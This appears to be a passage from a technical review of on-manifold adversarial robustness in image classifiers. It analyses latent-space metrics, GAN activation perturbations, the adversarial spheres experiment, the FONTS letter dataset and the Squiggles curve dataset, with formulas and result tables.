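Like Stutz and colleagues, Buzhinsky and colleagues use a separate generator g_i for each class i. The latent vector z again follows a standard Gaussian with d coordinates. For real images, they also need an encoder e_i, which maps an image of class i to a latent vector from which g_i approximately reconstructs it.

Two of the metrics involve no attacker. Latent generation accuracy is the probability that f(g_i(z)) = i for a random class i and a random latent vector z. Latent reconstruction accuracy is the probability that f(g_i(e_i(x))) = i for a real image x of class i. Both serve as baselines and also test the generator, since a good classifier may fail on badly generated images.

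The third metric, local latent noise accuracy, concerns a single image. It is the share of correct labels when random noise is added to the image's latent vector. Simply adding noise to z would give the generator vectors unlike those it was trained on. Let δ be another standard Gaussian vector, independent of z, and let ε be the noise level (not a pixel budget, as elsewhere). Each coordinate of z + ε·δ has variance 1 + ε². With 511 coordinates and ε = 1, the typical length of the vector grows from 22.6 to 32, although a standard Gaussian vector of this dimension rarely has a length more than 2 away from 22.6. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore rescale the sum:

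z′ = (z + ε·δ) / √(1 + ε²)

Each coordinate of z′ is a weighted sum of two independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance (1 + ε²)/(1 + ε²) = 1. The coordinates remain independent, so z′ has the same distribution as z. At ε = 0 it equals z, and as ε grows it approaches δ, which is independent of the original image. The correlation between z and z′ is 1/√(1 + ε²), or 0.89 at ε = 0.5 and 0.71 at ε = 1.

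Because the noise preserves the distribution, the average noise accuracy over all generated images equals the latent generation accuracy at every noise level. The average therefore can't rank classifiers by robustness, but noise accuracy on a single image can show how stable the prediction for that image is. For example, an ordinary classifier mislabelled one reconstructed image but correctly classified 82.5% of the noisy versions of that image at ε = 0.5. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that random noise was a very inefficient way to find errors.

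### The worst case and a misprinted definition

Their fourth metric, local latent adversarial robustness, is the probability density of the most likely noisy vector that causes an error. A low value means high robustness. For a fixed z, the noisy vector z′ is Gaussian around z/√(1 + ε²), with variance ε²/(1 + ε²) in each coordinate. Its density falls with distance from this centre, so the most likely error is the one closest to the centre.

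In their preprint, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) define the metric as the maximum of all thresholds τ for which f is right on every latent vector with density at least τ. This maximum doesn't exist, because if one threshold meets the condition, so does every larger one, which leaves fewer vectors to check. They must have meant the smallest threshold (strictly, the infimum). The journal version correctly describes the metric in words as the maximum likelihood of a latent adversarial perturbation, which is a maximum over misclassified vectors instead of thresholds.

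The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, for which Buzhinsky and colleagues convert the density into a distance:

latent score = min ‖Δ‖₂ / √d over Δ with f(g_i(z/√(1 + ε²) + Δ)) ≠ i

Dividing by √d scales a typical latent vector to length 1. The reported result is either the average score or the share of images whose score exceeds a threshold ρ, computed on either generated images or reconstructed real ones.

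This score differs from r_Z in two ways besides the division. It compares the prediction with the generator's class, so an image that f already mislabels scores 0. It also measures distance from a shortened copy of z, which is 11% shorter than z at ε = 0.5 and 29% shorter at ε = 1. Buzhinsky and colleagues call this shortening "decay" and observe that it moves images towards an average member of their class.

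Decay is harder to justify for an attack than for random noise. At ε = 1, random noise has a typical scaled length of 0.71 and restores the vector to its normal length. The smallest adversarial perturbations for photographs had an average scaled length of about 0.09 or less, so the perturbed vector typically has at most about 80% of the normal length. A standard Gaussian in 511 dimensions almost never produces a vector that short. The noise model therefore doesn't guarantee that adversarial latent vectors are typical, although the decayed images still looked much like the originals.

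A high latent density doesn't guarantee a plausible image. At ε = 0.5, about half of the smallest perturbations for faces produced visible artefacts, even though the perturbed latent vectors had a higher density than the originals. The images looked better at ε = 1.

### Gradient search in latent space

Buzhinsky and colleagues search for errors with a version of PGD that changes Δ instead of pixels. It lowers the margin, the classifier's score for class i minus its highest score for any other class. The gradient passes through both the classifier and the generator, and ρ limits the scaled length of Δ. The search stops when the margin becomes negative, meaning that f has made an error. To find the share of images whose smallest distance exceeds a given limit, they start from random points within that limit. To estimate the smallest distance, they start from Δ = 0 with a high limit of 2.5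 and small steps. The scaled length of Δ at the first error then becomes the limit for a new search from another point, with proportionally smaller steps. They used 12 restarts, except when estimating the smallest distances for photographs, where they used a single slower run after checking that restarts made little difference.

Buzhinsky and colleagues also tried DeepFool, which Fawzi and colleagues had used to measure latent distances on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and found that it often diverged. Limiting the size of the gradients fixed this, but the search then usually took more than a few steps. This is a reason to check the 2018 distances with another method, though it doesn't show that they are wrong, because the two studies used different generators. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that their own search overestimates latent distances and may therefore rank classifiers incorrectly.

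### Results for digits, faces and scenes

The main experiments used MNIST digits, CelebA photographs of faces labelled female or male, and LSUN photographs of bedrooms or church exteriors. For the digits, Buzhinsky and colleagues used GANs with 64 latent coordinates as generators and found latent vectors for real digits by gradient descent. For the photographs, they trained autoencoders that had 511 latent coordinates and could also generate new images.

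They trained small convolutional networks in five ways. The first group was trained for a single epoch (a pass of 100,000 images) to keep its accuracy low. The second was trained for up to eight epochs, and the third added ordinary data augmentation, such as small distortions and colour changes. The last two groups were networks from the second and third, trained further with strong Gaussian noise added to the pixels. This made them more robust to pixel attacks and took less computation than adversarial training. The preprint reports one network of each kind per dataset, and the journal version averages over three.

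The table gives the journal version's results. Pixel distance is the average length of the smallest pixel perturbation found, divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Pixel values range from −1 to 1. The last two columns cover rebuilt real images at ε = 0.5, with a limit of 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for photographs.

| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent score | Share above limit |
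|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One epoch | 98.0% | 0.068 | 0.302 | 40.6% |
| Digits | Several epochs | 99.1% | 0.075 | 0.339 | 47.3% |
| Digits | Augmentation | 98.8% | 0.115 | 0.347 | 45.4% |
| Digits | Noise | 98.9% | 0.167 | 0.336 | 43.4% |
| Digits | Augmentation and noise | 98.3% | 0.170 | 0.342 | 40.3% |
| Faces | One epoch | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.070 | 22.0% |
| Faces | Several epochs | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.095 | 33.8% |
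| Faces | Augmentation | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.090 | 30.4% |
| Faces | Noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.088 | 26.6% |
| Faces | Augmentation and noise | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.082 | 24.2% |
| Scenes | One epoch | 93.9% | 0.0017 | 0.065 | 31.7% |
| Scenes | Several epochs | 98.4% | 0.0023 | 0.098 | 44.4% |
| Scenes | Augmentation | 97.4% | 0.0036 | 0.099 | 41.5% |
| Scenes | Noise | 92.8% | 0.0140 | 0.103 | 37.6% |
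| Scenes | Augmentation and noise | 93.6% | 0.0149 | 0.094 | 32.2% |

On faces, the five groups ranked in the same order by clean accuracy, latent score and share above the limit. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On scenes, the noise-trained networks were the least accurate but had the highest average latent score. The scene results are also less reliable because the scene generators produced images with visible flaws.

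Training with noise gives the clearest test of the link between the latent score and pixel robustness, because each noise-trained group started from a group without noise. Noise raised the pixel distance by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2 on digits and 4 to 6 on photographs. In the same six comparisons, the average latent score changed by less than 10%, falling in five and rising in one, and the share above the limit fell in all six.

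In the preprint, Buzhinsky and colleagues reported no association, or even a negative one, between pixel robustness and latent robustness on faces and scenes. In the journal version, which covers three times as many networks, they call the results inconclusive because pixel robustness had a small positive correlation with the average latent scores but a negative one with the shares above the limit. They suggest that the correlations may differ in sign because the two statistics came from different searches. The signs could also differ if noise training made latent distances more uniform, leaving fewer images with very low scores and fewer with high ones.

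Pixel robustness did affect how far the image moved. The smallest latent perturbations were about as long for noise-trained networks as for other networks, but they changed the image more, both in pixel distance and to the eye. The generator g(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, z₂) shows how this can happen. Suppose one classifier changes its label at z₂ = 0.5 and another at z₁ = 0.5. Starting from z = (0, 0), both have r_Z = 0.5, but the image moves by 0.5 for the first and by 5 for the second, so the second is ten times as robust in image space.

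### Why the latent score follows accuracy

A small part of the link between accuracy and the latent score comes from giving mislabelled images a score of 0. On rebuilt faces, the error rate was 4.9% for the one-epoch networks and 1.6% for the networks trained for several epochs. The extra errors would lower the average score by about 3%, but the measured difference is 26%.

Geometry can explain more of it. Suppose that the latent vectors f mislabels form a half-space at distance b from the origin. The accuracy is then Φ(b), and when errors are rare, the average distance from a random latent vector to the half-space is almost exactly b. This gives

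latent score ≈ Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √d

For rebuilt faces, this formula predicts scores of 0.073 for the one-epoch networks and 0.095 for those trained for several epochs, and the measured scores are 0.070 and 0.095. On this dataset, the latent score of networks trained without noise therefore adds little information beyond what we could have estimated from their accuracy on rebuilt images.

The formula fails for the noise-trained networks on scenes, where it predicts 0.056 but the measured score is 0.103. For Gaussian latent vectors without decay, the isoperimetric inequality implies that a half-space is, on average, at least as far away as any other error region with the same probability. The higher measured score must therefore come from decay, from searches that missed closer errors, or from real scenes whose latent vectors don't follow a Gaussian distribution. None of these would make the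 classifier more robust in the sense of r_Z.

Earlier work found that a classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise largely determines its distance to the nearest error. As a related explanation, Buzhinsky and colleagues speculate that a similar relation may hold in latent space. Stutz and colleagues make the stronger claim that on-manifold robustness is simply generalisation.

A smaller experiment on ImageNet used the BigGAN generator and five pretrained classifiers. Fooling the only pixel-robust classifier took pixel perturbations 14 times as large as fooling ResNeXt-50, the most accurate of the five, but its latent score at ε = 0.5 was only 10% higher (0.077 against 0.070). It still had the highest average latent score, although its accuracy was 20 percentage points below that of ResNeXt-50. Correlations between accuracy and the latent metrics ranged from 0.47 to 0.68, which could easily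 be due to chance with only five classifiers.

### Perturbing activations inside a GAN

A latent vector is only the input to a generator, whose layers then turn it into an image step by step. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, perturbed the activations, or intermediate values, of these layers as well. If a GAN is a sequence of layers g₁ to g_n, the activations of layer i become

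a_i = g_i(a_(i−1)) + σ_i · p_i

Here p_i is the perturbation and σ_i contains the standard deviation of each activation, so a perturbation of size 1 is a comparable change for every neuron. The total size is the Euclidean length of all the p_i together.

Perturbing only the input z would give an ordinary latent attack, and perturbing only the final output would give a pixel attack. Perturbing intermediate activations can produce images outside the generator's range, because later layers may receive activations that no latent vector produces. In BigGAN, early layers mostly affect the setting and the shapes of objects, while later layers affect texture and other fine detail.

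Dunn and colleagues chose a random wrong label for each image and gradually relaxed a limit on the perturbation's size until the classifier gave that label. A labeller who didn't know the study's purpose then checked the images, and the researchers discarded any that no longer showed the original class. This check is an advantage over the latent scores of Buzhinsky and colleagues, who acknowledge that their metrics don't show whether a changed prediction is a mistake. The true gender of a generated face, for instance, is not well defined.

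They tested two ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on pixels, a standard ResNet-50, and a more accurate EfficientNet. The table gives the average size of the perturbations that caused the chosen error.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on Euclidean perturbations | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained on maximum-norm perturbations | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
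| ResNet-50, standard | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Adversarial training on pixels reduced robustness only to perturbations of the first six layers, although the abstract describes it as counterproductive. In those layers, the perturbations needed to fool the adversarially trained networks were about a third as large as those needed to fool the standard ResNet-50. They were about 5 times as large in the middle layers, 14 to 19 times as large in the last layers, and more than 8 times as large when the attack could change every layer. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape, which would make it more sensitive to changes in shape. On MNIST, adversarial training did not affect robustness to such coarse changes.

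The numbers also show that the search often missed the smallest perturbation. An attacker who may change every layer can change only the middle six, so the smallest perturbation across all layers can't be larger than the smallest in those six. Yet EfficientNet's average is 36 for all layers and 22 for the middle six, and the order is also reversed for both adversarially trained networks. Discarding different images in the two settings may account for some of this. The threefold difference in the first six layers is larger than these reversals, but it could still be distorted if the search worked better on some classifiers than on others.

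The pixel-robust classifier of Buzhinsky and colleagues had the highest average latent score on BigGAN images. Dunn and colleagues' results for early layers would suggest a low score, since changes to those layers are the closest to latent perturbations. But the attacks differed. Buzhinsky and colleagues changed only the latent vector and accepted any wrong label, while Dunn and colleagues changed several layers and required a particular wrong label. Together, the two studies suggest that pixel robustness doesn't reliably carry over to coarse changes, but they don't establish that it makes classifiers worse against them.

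### The dependence on latent coordinates

Rescaling a latent coordinate can reverse the ranking of two classifiers by r_Z. Let g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂), and suppose that, starting from the image (0, 0), classifier A changes its label at x₁ = 1 and classifier B at x₂ = 2. Then r_Z is 1 for A and 2 for B. Now replace g with h(w₁, w₂) = (w₁/10, w₂), which has the same range. Reaching x₁ = 1 now requires changing w₁ by 10, so r_Z is 10 for A and still 2 for B, which makes A the more robust classifier by r_Z. Because r_in and r_unc are measured in image space, they remain 1 for A and 2 for B.

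One remedy is to require the latent vector to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. This excludes h, because w₁ would need a standard deviation of 10 to produce the same distribution of images as g. Buzhinsky and colleagues fix the Gaussian for other reasons. Adding their noise preserves the distribution, and likelihood can be expressed as Euclidean distance. They note that a uniform distribution on a sphere would also work, whereas adding Laplace noise to a Laplace vector doesn't give another Laplace vector.

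Fixing the latent distribution as a Gaussian doesn't fully determine latent distances. Let g(z) = z again, but let the label depend on the sign of x₁, so that r_Z = 2 at the image (2, 0). A second generator could rotate each latent vector about the origin by 10 radians per unit of its length. The Gaussian is rotationally symmetric, so this generator produces exactly the same distribution of images. But lengthening a latent vector by 0.16 now turns its image by slightly more than 90 degrees. This changes the label at (2, 0), so r_Z falls from 2 to at most 0.16. The second generator stretches distances more than g does, but the Gaussian requirement doesn't exclude it.

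Dividing by √d also makes the score depend on the number of latent coordinates. If we add 192 coordinates that the generator ignores to a 64-dimensional latent space, r_Z stays the same but the scaled distance halves. This affects comparisons between datasets. For networks trained for several epochs, the latent score is 0.339 on digits and 0.095 on faces, a ratio of 3.6. Multiplying these scores by √64 and √511 respectively gives Euclidean distances of about 2.7 and 2.1, a ratio of only 1.3. Most of the difference in scores therefore comes from the number of latent coordinates, although Buzhinsky and colleagues attribute the very large perturbations on digits to the simplicity of the task.

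A second remedy measures each latent step by how far it moves the image. If J is the generator's Jacobian at z, a small step Δ moves the image by approximately JΔ, which has length

√(Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ)

The matrix JᵀJ thus defines a metric on latent space. Adding up these lengths along a path gives the length of the corresponding path in image space, and the distance between two latent vectors is the length of the shortest such path. This distance doesn't depend on the choice of latent coordinates. For example, moving w₁ by 10 with h has the same length, 1, as moving z₁ by 1 with g.

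Close to a decision boundary, we can estimate the distance without tracing a path. If s is the classifier's margin, v is its gradient with respect to z, and JᵀJ is invertible, then

latent distance ≈ s / ‖v‖, Jacobian distance ≈ s / √(vᵀ (JᵀJ)⁻¹ v)

For g(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, z₂) and a label that changes when z₁ + z₂ reaches 1, the margin at the origin is 1 and v is (−1, −1). The latent distance is 0.71. The Jacobian distance is 0.995, which equals the image-space distance to the nearest generated image with a different label.

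On a curved range, the Jacobian distance to a changed label can exceed r_in because the path must stay within the range. For example, on the U-shaped curve with arms of length 1, the path from the left tip to the label change at the bottom has length 1 + π/2 ≈ 2.57, while r_in is 2.

The Jacobian metric also brings back the pixel norm that latent distance was meant to avoid. Shifting an object slightly may change many pixels and count as a large step, even if a person would hardly notice it. One could replace the pixel norm with a distance closer to human perception, but the score would then depend on the choice of that distance.

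## Experiments on data whose true distribution is known

A learned generator only approximates real data. When a classifier seems to fail on a generated image, the classifier may be wrong, the image may be badly generated, or the attack may have changed the true class. Researchers can tell these cases apart if they write the generating process themselves. They can then keep an attack exactly on the data manifold, compute how far an ordinary adversarial example is from it, and in some cases recompute the true label after the attack. However, the data are much simpler than photographs. Three studies have used points on spheres, letters in many typefaces, and curves that may or may not cross themselves.

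### Rare errors on two spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) centered two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, at the origin of a 500-dimensional space. Each data point is a random Gaussian vector rescaled to length 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. A classifier that checks whether the input is longer than 1.15 is perfect. For this classifier, r_in is 0.3 and r_unc is 0.15, so r_in is exactly twice r_unc, the factor that Theorem 2 of Fawzi and colleagues allows.

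"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to classify points from two concentric spheres, using 50 million fresh points. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, which puts its error rate below about 1 in 7 million with 95% confidence. The paper then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step, so the point stays on its own sphere and keeps its true label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Even the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

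This distance is an upper estimate of in-distribution robustness, measured between inputs and based on errors instead of changed predictions. It is small even compared with the distance of 0.3 between the spheres. At least on these data, then, a classifier also has weaknesses on the data manifold. With fewer than 100 dimensions, however, the same attack found no errors once training had progressed far enough, and with 100 dimensions the average distance settled at about 0.7.

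A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be so close. It squares the values of its hidden neurons, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid:

Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

Here z is a rotated copy of the input, and the coefficients αᵢ depend on the trained weights. The network is perfect exactly when every αᵢ is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it met this condition. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside this range. The main text puts the number outside at 325 out of 500 and the estimated error rate at 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

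For a random point, the sum mixes all 500 coefficients, so the ones that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it lowers the average loss. When Gilmer and colleagues trained from a perfect set of weights, the average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

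### From error rate to distance

Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, the average distance to these errors is largest when they form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so most points are close to the equator and even a small cap comes near them. For large n, this gives the limit that Gilmer and colleagues use:

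average distance to an error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling it requires reducing the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. Like the later theorem of Zhang and colleagues, this one assumes the classifier makes some mistakes, so it doesn't restrict a perfect classifier.

The experiment covered 60 networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, to test how close real networks come to the limit. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters showed nearly the same relation between error rate and distance as the quadratic network.

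The very accurate network did less well. It made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is probably below 3 in 10 million. The limit at that rate is 0.22, and a lower rate would raise it. The measured distance of 0.18 is therefore at least about a fifth below the limit. A cap at that distance would have caused about 300 errors in the test, so the network's errors must be spread out less favourably than a cap.

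Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the only way to make a classifier much more robust on these data is to reduce its error rate. This follows for errors on the spheres if the network is already near the limit. The argument doesn't cover perturbations that leave the spheres, which can have any additional effect, as with the tilted classifier. The data also don't force a classifier to make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for two spheres that needs only a modest amount of data. The classifier links points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. With radii 1 and 1.3, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one on each about 1.64. The classifier therefore links only the inner points, and a small perturbation of a test point doesn't change which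 points it links.

The relation between error rate and distance is much looser on MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region, a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. It contains 1% of the digits, and the average distance to it is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% but an average distance of only 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated average distance of 5.0, which may be too high because attacks can miss the nearest error. A half-space along a direction with little variance can be closer than any of these, with an average distance of 0.084 and an error rate of 0.01%. These distances are unconstrained, so some of the variation may arise because perturbations can leave the data manifold.

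### Letters with known transformations

In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele describe FONTS, a set of 1.12 million images of the letters A to J. They wanted images that people can read and a manifold they could still control. They took 1,000 typefaces and applied 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scaling and rotation to each letter in each typeface. The images are 28 by 28 pixels, with 960,000 for training and 160,000 for testing, of which the main experiments used 40,000.

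Each transformation has six parameters: two for shift, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation. The program that applies the transformation is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how the classifier's loss changes with each parameter and adjust the parameters while keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The resulting image lies exactly on the manifold and keeps its assigned label. The letter may still be misread, because rotations go up to 90 degrees in either direction and an H on its side can look like an I with serifs.

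They also trained a generator for each class of four datasets: FONTS, EMNIST (handwritten characters, here only digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CelebA (faces labelled male or female). Each generator is a VAE-GAN, a VAE also trained, as in a GAN, to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Training keeps the distribution of latent vectors close to a standard Gaussian. FONTS is the only dataset on which they could compare attacks on the true manifold with attacks on a learned one.

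For the main experiments, Stutz and colleagues ran PGD on the pixels and on the transformation or latent vector, with the budgets of 0.3 described earlier. They repeated the tests with Euclidean budgets of 1.5 for pixels and 0.3 for latent vectors, with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that penalises long perturbations instead of capping their length, and with perturbations transferred from another network.

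### The angle between perturbations and the manifold

Given an adversarial letter, Stutz and colleagues searched for the transformation that produces the closest image on the manifold. This image was usually very similar to the original test image, so the perturbation had hardly moved the letter along the manifold and mostly pointed away from it. The true manifold is unknown for EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so they approximated it with the flat space spanned by the differences between an image and its 50 nearest neighbours. Ordinary adversarial examples were again clearly further from this space than test images or on-manifold adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues describe ordinary perturbations as often nearly orthogonal to the manifold.

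A random perturbation would also be nearly orthogonal to the manifold. The images have 784 pixels and the manifold has only six dimensions, so a random direction in pixel space makes an angle of about 85 degrees with it. The angle with the flat space spanned by 50 neighbours is about 75 degrees. The finding that adversarial examples leave the manifold is well supported, but their steep angle would be evidence of a special weakness in off-manifold directions only if it were clearly larger than these values.

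Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a right angle. If training has made the loss constant along the manifold near an image, the gradient of the loss has no component along the manifold there. The loss therefore rises fastest in a direction perpendicular to the manifold.

The assumption can hold only approximately. If the loss were constant on the manifold near an image, there would be no on-manifold adversarial examples there, but the same experiments found many. The standard attack also follows the signs of the gradient, which usually point in a different direction from the gradient itself. In a two-pixel example with a manifold along (1, 2), the gradient (2, −1) is perpendicular to the manifold, but the sign step (1, −1) is only about 72 degrees from it.

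### On-manifold errors and test error

Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images and the training method to get networks with different error rates. More training images lowered both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack. In the tests with Euclidean budgets, the relation between these two rates was roughly linear on FONTS and EMNIST. The relation also appeared with fully connected networks and with versions of ResNet and VGG.

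The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed as test error fell, except for networks trained on pixel perturbations. For fully connected networks, it stayed near 100% whatever the test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to these attacks is independent of generalisation (accuracy on new images), which supports their view that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict.

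A success rate near 100% is a poor test of independence from the amount of training data, though. If more data moved the nearest pixel perturbation from 0.05 to 0.15, a budget of 0.3 would still allow it, and the success rate wouldn't change. The Euclidean tests on convolutional networks showed the same pattern and are more informative, because their success rates were not all 100%. But a success rate at one budget still can't rule out a change in distance. The MNIST results of Gilmer and colleagues suggest that this distance should be measured directly.

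Stutz and colleagues go further for the on-manifold attack and say that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization". In one sense this follows from the definition, because an on-manifold error is an error on an image that the data distribution could produce, so a test set could contain it. But in practice a test set may be far too small to contain such errors. On the spheres, a network can make no errors on 20 million random points and still have an error near almost every one of them.

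Test error is an average over random images, while on-manifold robustness depends on the worst image within a latent budget. Sets of errors with the same total probability can lie within that budget of very different shares of latent vectors, as the earlier comparison of a half-space with a strip showed. Test error therefore determines on-manifold robustness only if the errors of different networks have similar shapes. The results for the 60 networks trained on spheres suggest that this can happen, but the definitions of the two quantities do not guarantee it.

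The success rate also depends on the attack. On EMNIST, where test errors were at most about 6%, the Euclidean attack with a fixed budget succeeded on roughly 3% of images or fewer, while the attack of Carlini and Wagner succeeded on around 50% to 60%. Both success rates rose with test error, but a success rate can't be the same as an error rate, because it differed by a factor of about 20 between the two attacks.

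The correlation between the attack's success rate and test error can't by itself establish that the attack found genuine errors. In one experiment, Stutz and colleagues replaced the separate generators for each class with a single generator for all classes, which allowed latent steps to cross from one class into another. They reduced the latent budget to 0.1, but some attacked digits still changed their true class. The success rate therefore included correct predictions counted as errors, and it still rose with test error.

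The results also depend on the quality of the generator. On Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, the attacked images differed visibly from real ones, and on Fashion-MNIST the relation with test error was less clear than on FONTS and EMNIST. Some of the failures on Fashion-MNIST may be reactions to flaws in the generated images, so classifying real clothing more accurately would not necessarily prevent them. The transfer attacks gave weaker results because their success rate on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST sometimes fell from 80% or more to 10% or less, which left little variation to explain.

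### Training on on-manifold perturbations

If on-manifold adversarial examples are errors on plausible images, training on them should improve accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this by making half of each training batch adversarial. With a separate generator for each class, on-manifold adversarial training reduced test error compared with ordinary training but didn't improve robustness to pixel attacks. Training on pixel perturbations improved that robustness but made the task harder, because the network also had to learn to ignore patterns that don't occur in the data.

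The experiments used attacks of different strengths in training. For pixel attacks, stopping as soon as the predicted label changed, instead of continuing to raise the loss, gave better accuracy but less robustness. For on-manifold attacks, changing the strength made little difference. Random perturbations were not effective either in pixel space or on the manifold, so the benefit came from searching for errors and not merely from adding variety to the training images.

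With the single generator for all classes, the benefit disappeared, and test error on FONTS and EMNIST was slightly higher than after ordinary training. This is expected when an attack turns a 4 into a 9 and the classifier is still trained to label it a 4. The advantage of on-manifold training therefore depends on perturbations that preserve the true label, and the separate generators ensure this only as well as they have learned their classes.

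Stutz and colleagues use the same point to dispute an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness must conflict on certain data. In a two-dimensional version of that data, the label y is 1 or −1, the first coordinate equals y with probability 0.9, and the second is Gaussian with mean 3y and variance 1. An attacker who may change a coordinate by 6 can move a point from (−1, 3) to (−1, −3), which changes an accurate classifier's answer from 1 to −1. Because we know the distribution, we can calculate that the label −1 is about 600 million times as likely as 1 at the new point. By Stutz and colleagues' definition, the classifier is therefore right to change its answer, and the new point is not an adversarial example. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on their definition. The conflict remains under the usual loss, which keeps the original label.

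### Curves whose labels a program can recompute

In both the sphere and the letter experiments, the attack could never reach the true boundary between classes because each class had its own manifold. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) instead put both classes on one manifold and used a program to recompute the label after every attack. This let them check whether an on-manifold error was a blatant mistake or occurred on a hard image close to the true boundary.

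The Squiggles dataset contains images of curves, and the classifier has to decide whether each curve crosses itself. In the main version, 1,200 latent numbers set the height, frequency and phase of 300 waves, whose sum traces the curve. A program computes 100 points along the curve, rescales them to a standard size and draws them as a 60 by 60 pixel greyscale image. Every step from the latent numbers to the image has usable gradients. The label depends on whether the line joining the same 100 points crosses itself.

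The task requires a lot of data. A ResNet-34 reached 89.35% accuracy when trained on about 33,000 images and 97.95% when trained on 2 million. For the main experiments, Kindermans and Staats trained on 66 million images without repeating any, and accuracy reached 98.75%.

To estimate how hard each image is, they looked for the shortest latent step that changes its true label. They tried nine budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8 and used gradients from a network trained on a different family of curves, so that the search wouldn't share the errors of the network under study. The smallest budget was enough to change the true label of 6% of ordinary test images, but 53% of the images that the classifier had mislabelled. So most of its ordinary mistakes were very close to the true boundary, and the change that took them across it was often hard to see.

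They then attacked the classifier itself in latent space. The true label usually survived at small budgets. Even the earlier search for label changes left about 94% of labels intact at a budget of 0.01875. As the budget grew, the attack changed the true label more often. Measured against the recomputed labels, the attack was most effective at a budget of 0.075, where it reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 94.8%. This was a limited success, although it quadrupled the error rate. The misclassified images it found were closer to the true boundary than typical images, but farther from it than the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

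A pixel attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. It worked on both easy and hard images. The latent attack added over 90% fewer errors than the pixel attack. The two budgets are in different units, but this comparison is fairer than most because no latent budget up to 4.8 did more damage than one of 0.075.

However, the best latent attack could be considerably stronger than the one they used. Accuracy rose again at larger budgets, which can't happen with a perfect search, since every latent vector within 0.075 of the start is also within 4.8. The attack pushes the classifier away from the original label, but once the input crosses the true class boundary, the new prediction is correct and the attack has failed. An attacker who wanted real errors would check the true label during the search and keep any error found. The 94.8% figure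 is therefore an upper estimate of accuracy under the worst latent attack, and the gap between latent and pixel attacks may be smaller than it appears.

### Adding noise to fill the space around the manifold

Kindermans and Staats reasoned that if adversarial examples work by leaving the manifold, training on a thicker manifold should remove most of them. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. Accuracy against attacks with the same pixel budget of 0.15 rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were mostly on hard images, close to the true boundary. They concluded that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks.

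The improvement is large, but this explanation is doubtful. The argument is that a perturbation of length 0.15 is well within the thickened manifold because the noise has a typical length of 4.8. In 3,600 dimensions, though, such noise almost always has a length between 4.6 and 5.0. A perturbation of length 0.15 has a high probability density, but noise this short practically never occurs, so training with noise didn't show the classifier examples like the attacked images.

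Another explanation is that noise makes the data vary in every direction, so training tends to shrink the off-manifold weights, which it would otherwise never change according to the theory of Melamed and colleagues. The classifier would then become less sensitive to off-manifold perturbations of any length. In this explanation, noise still helps by addressing off-manifold directions, but the attacked images don't have to lie on the thickened manifold. The noise didn't eliminate the weakness, though. When Kindermans and Staats split the attacks on the noise-trained network into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, the off-manifold part still accounted for most of the attacks' power.

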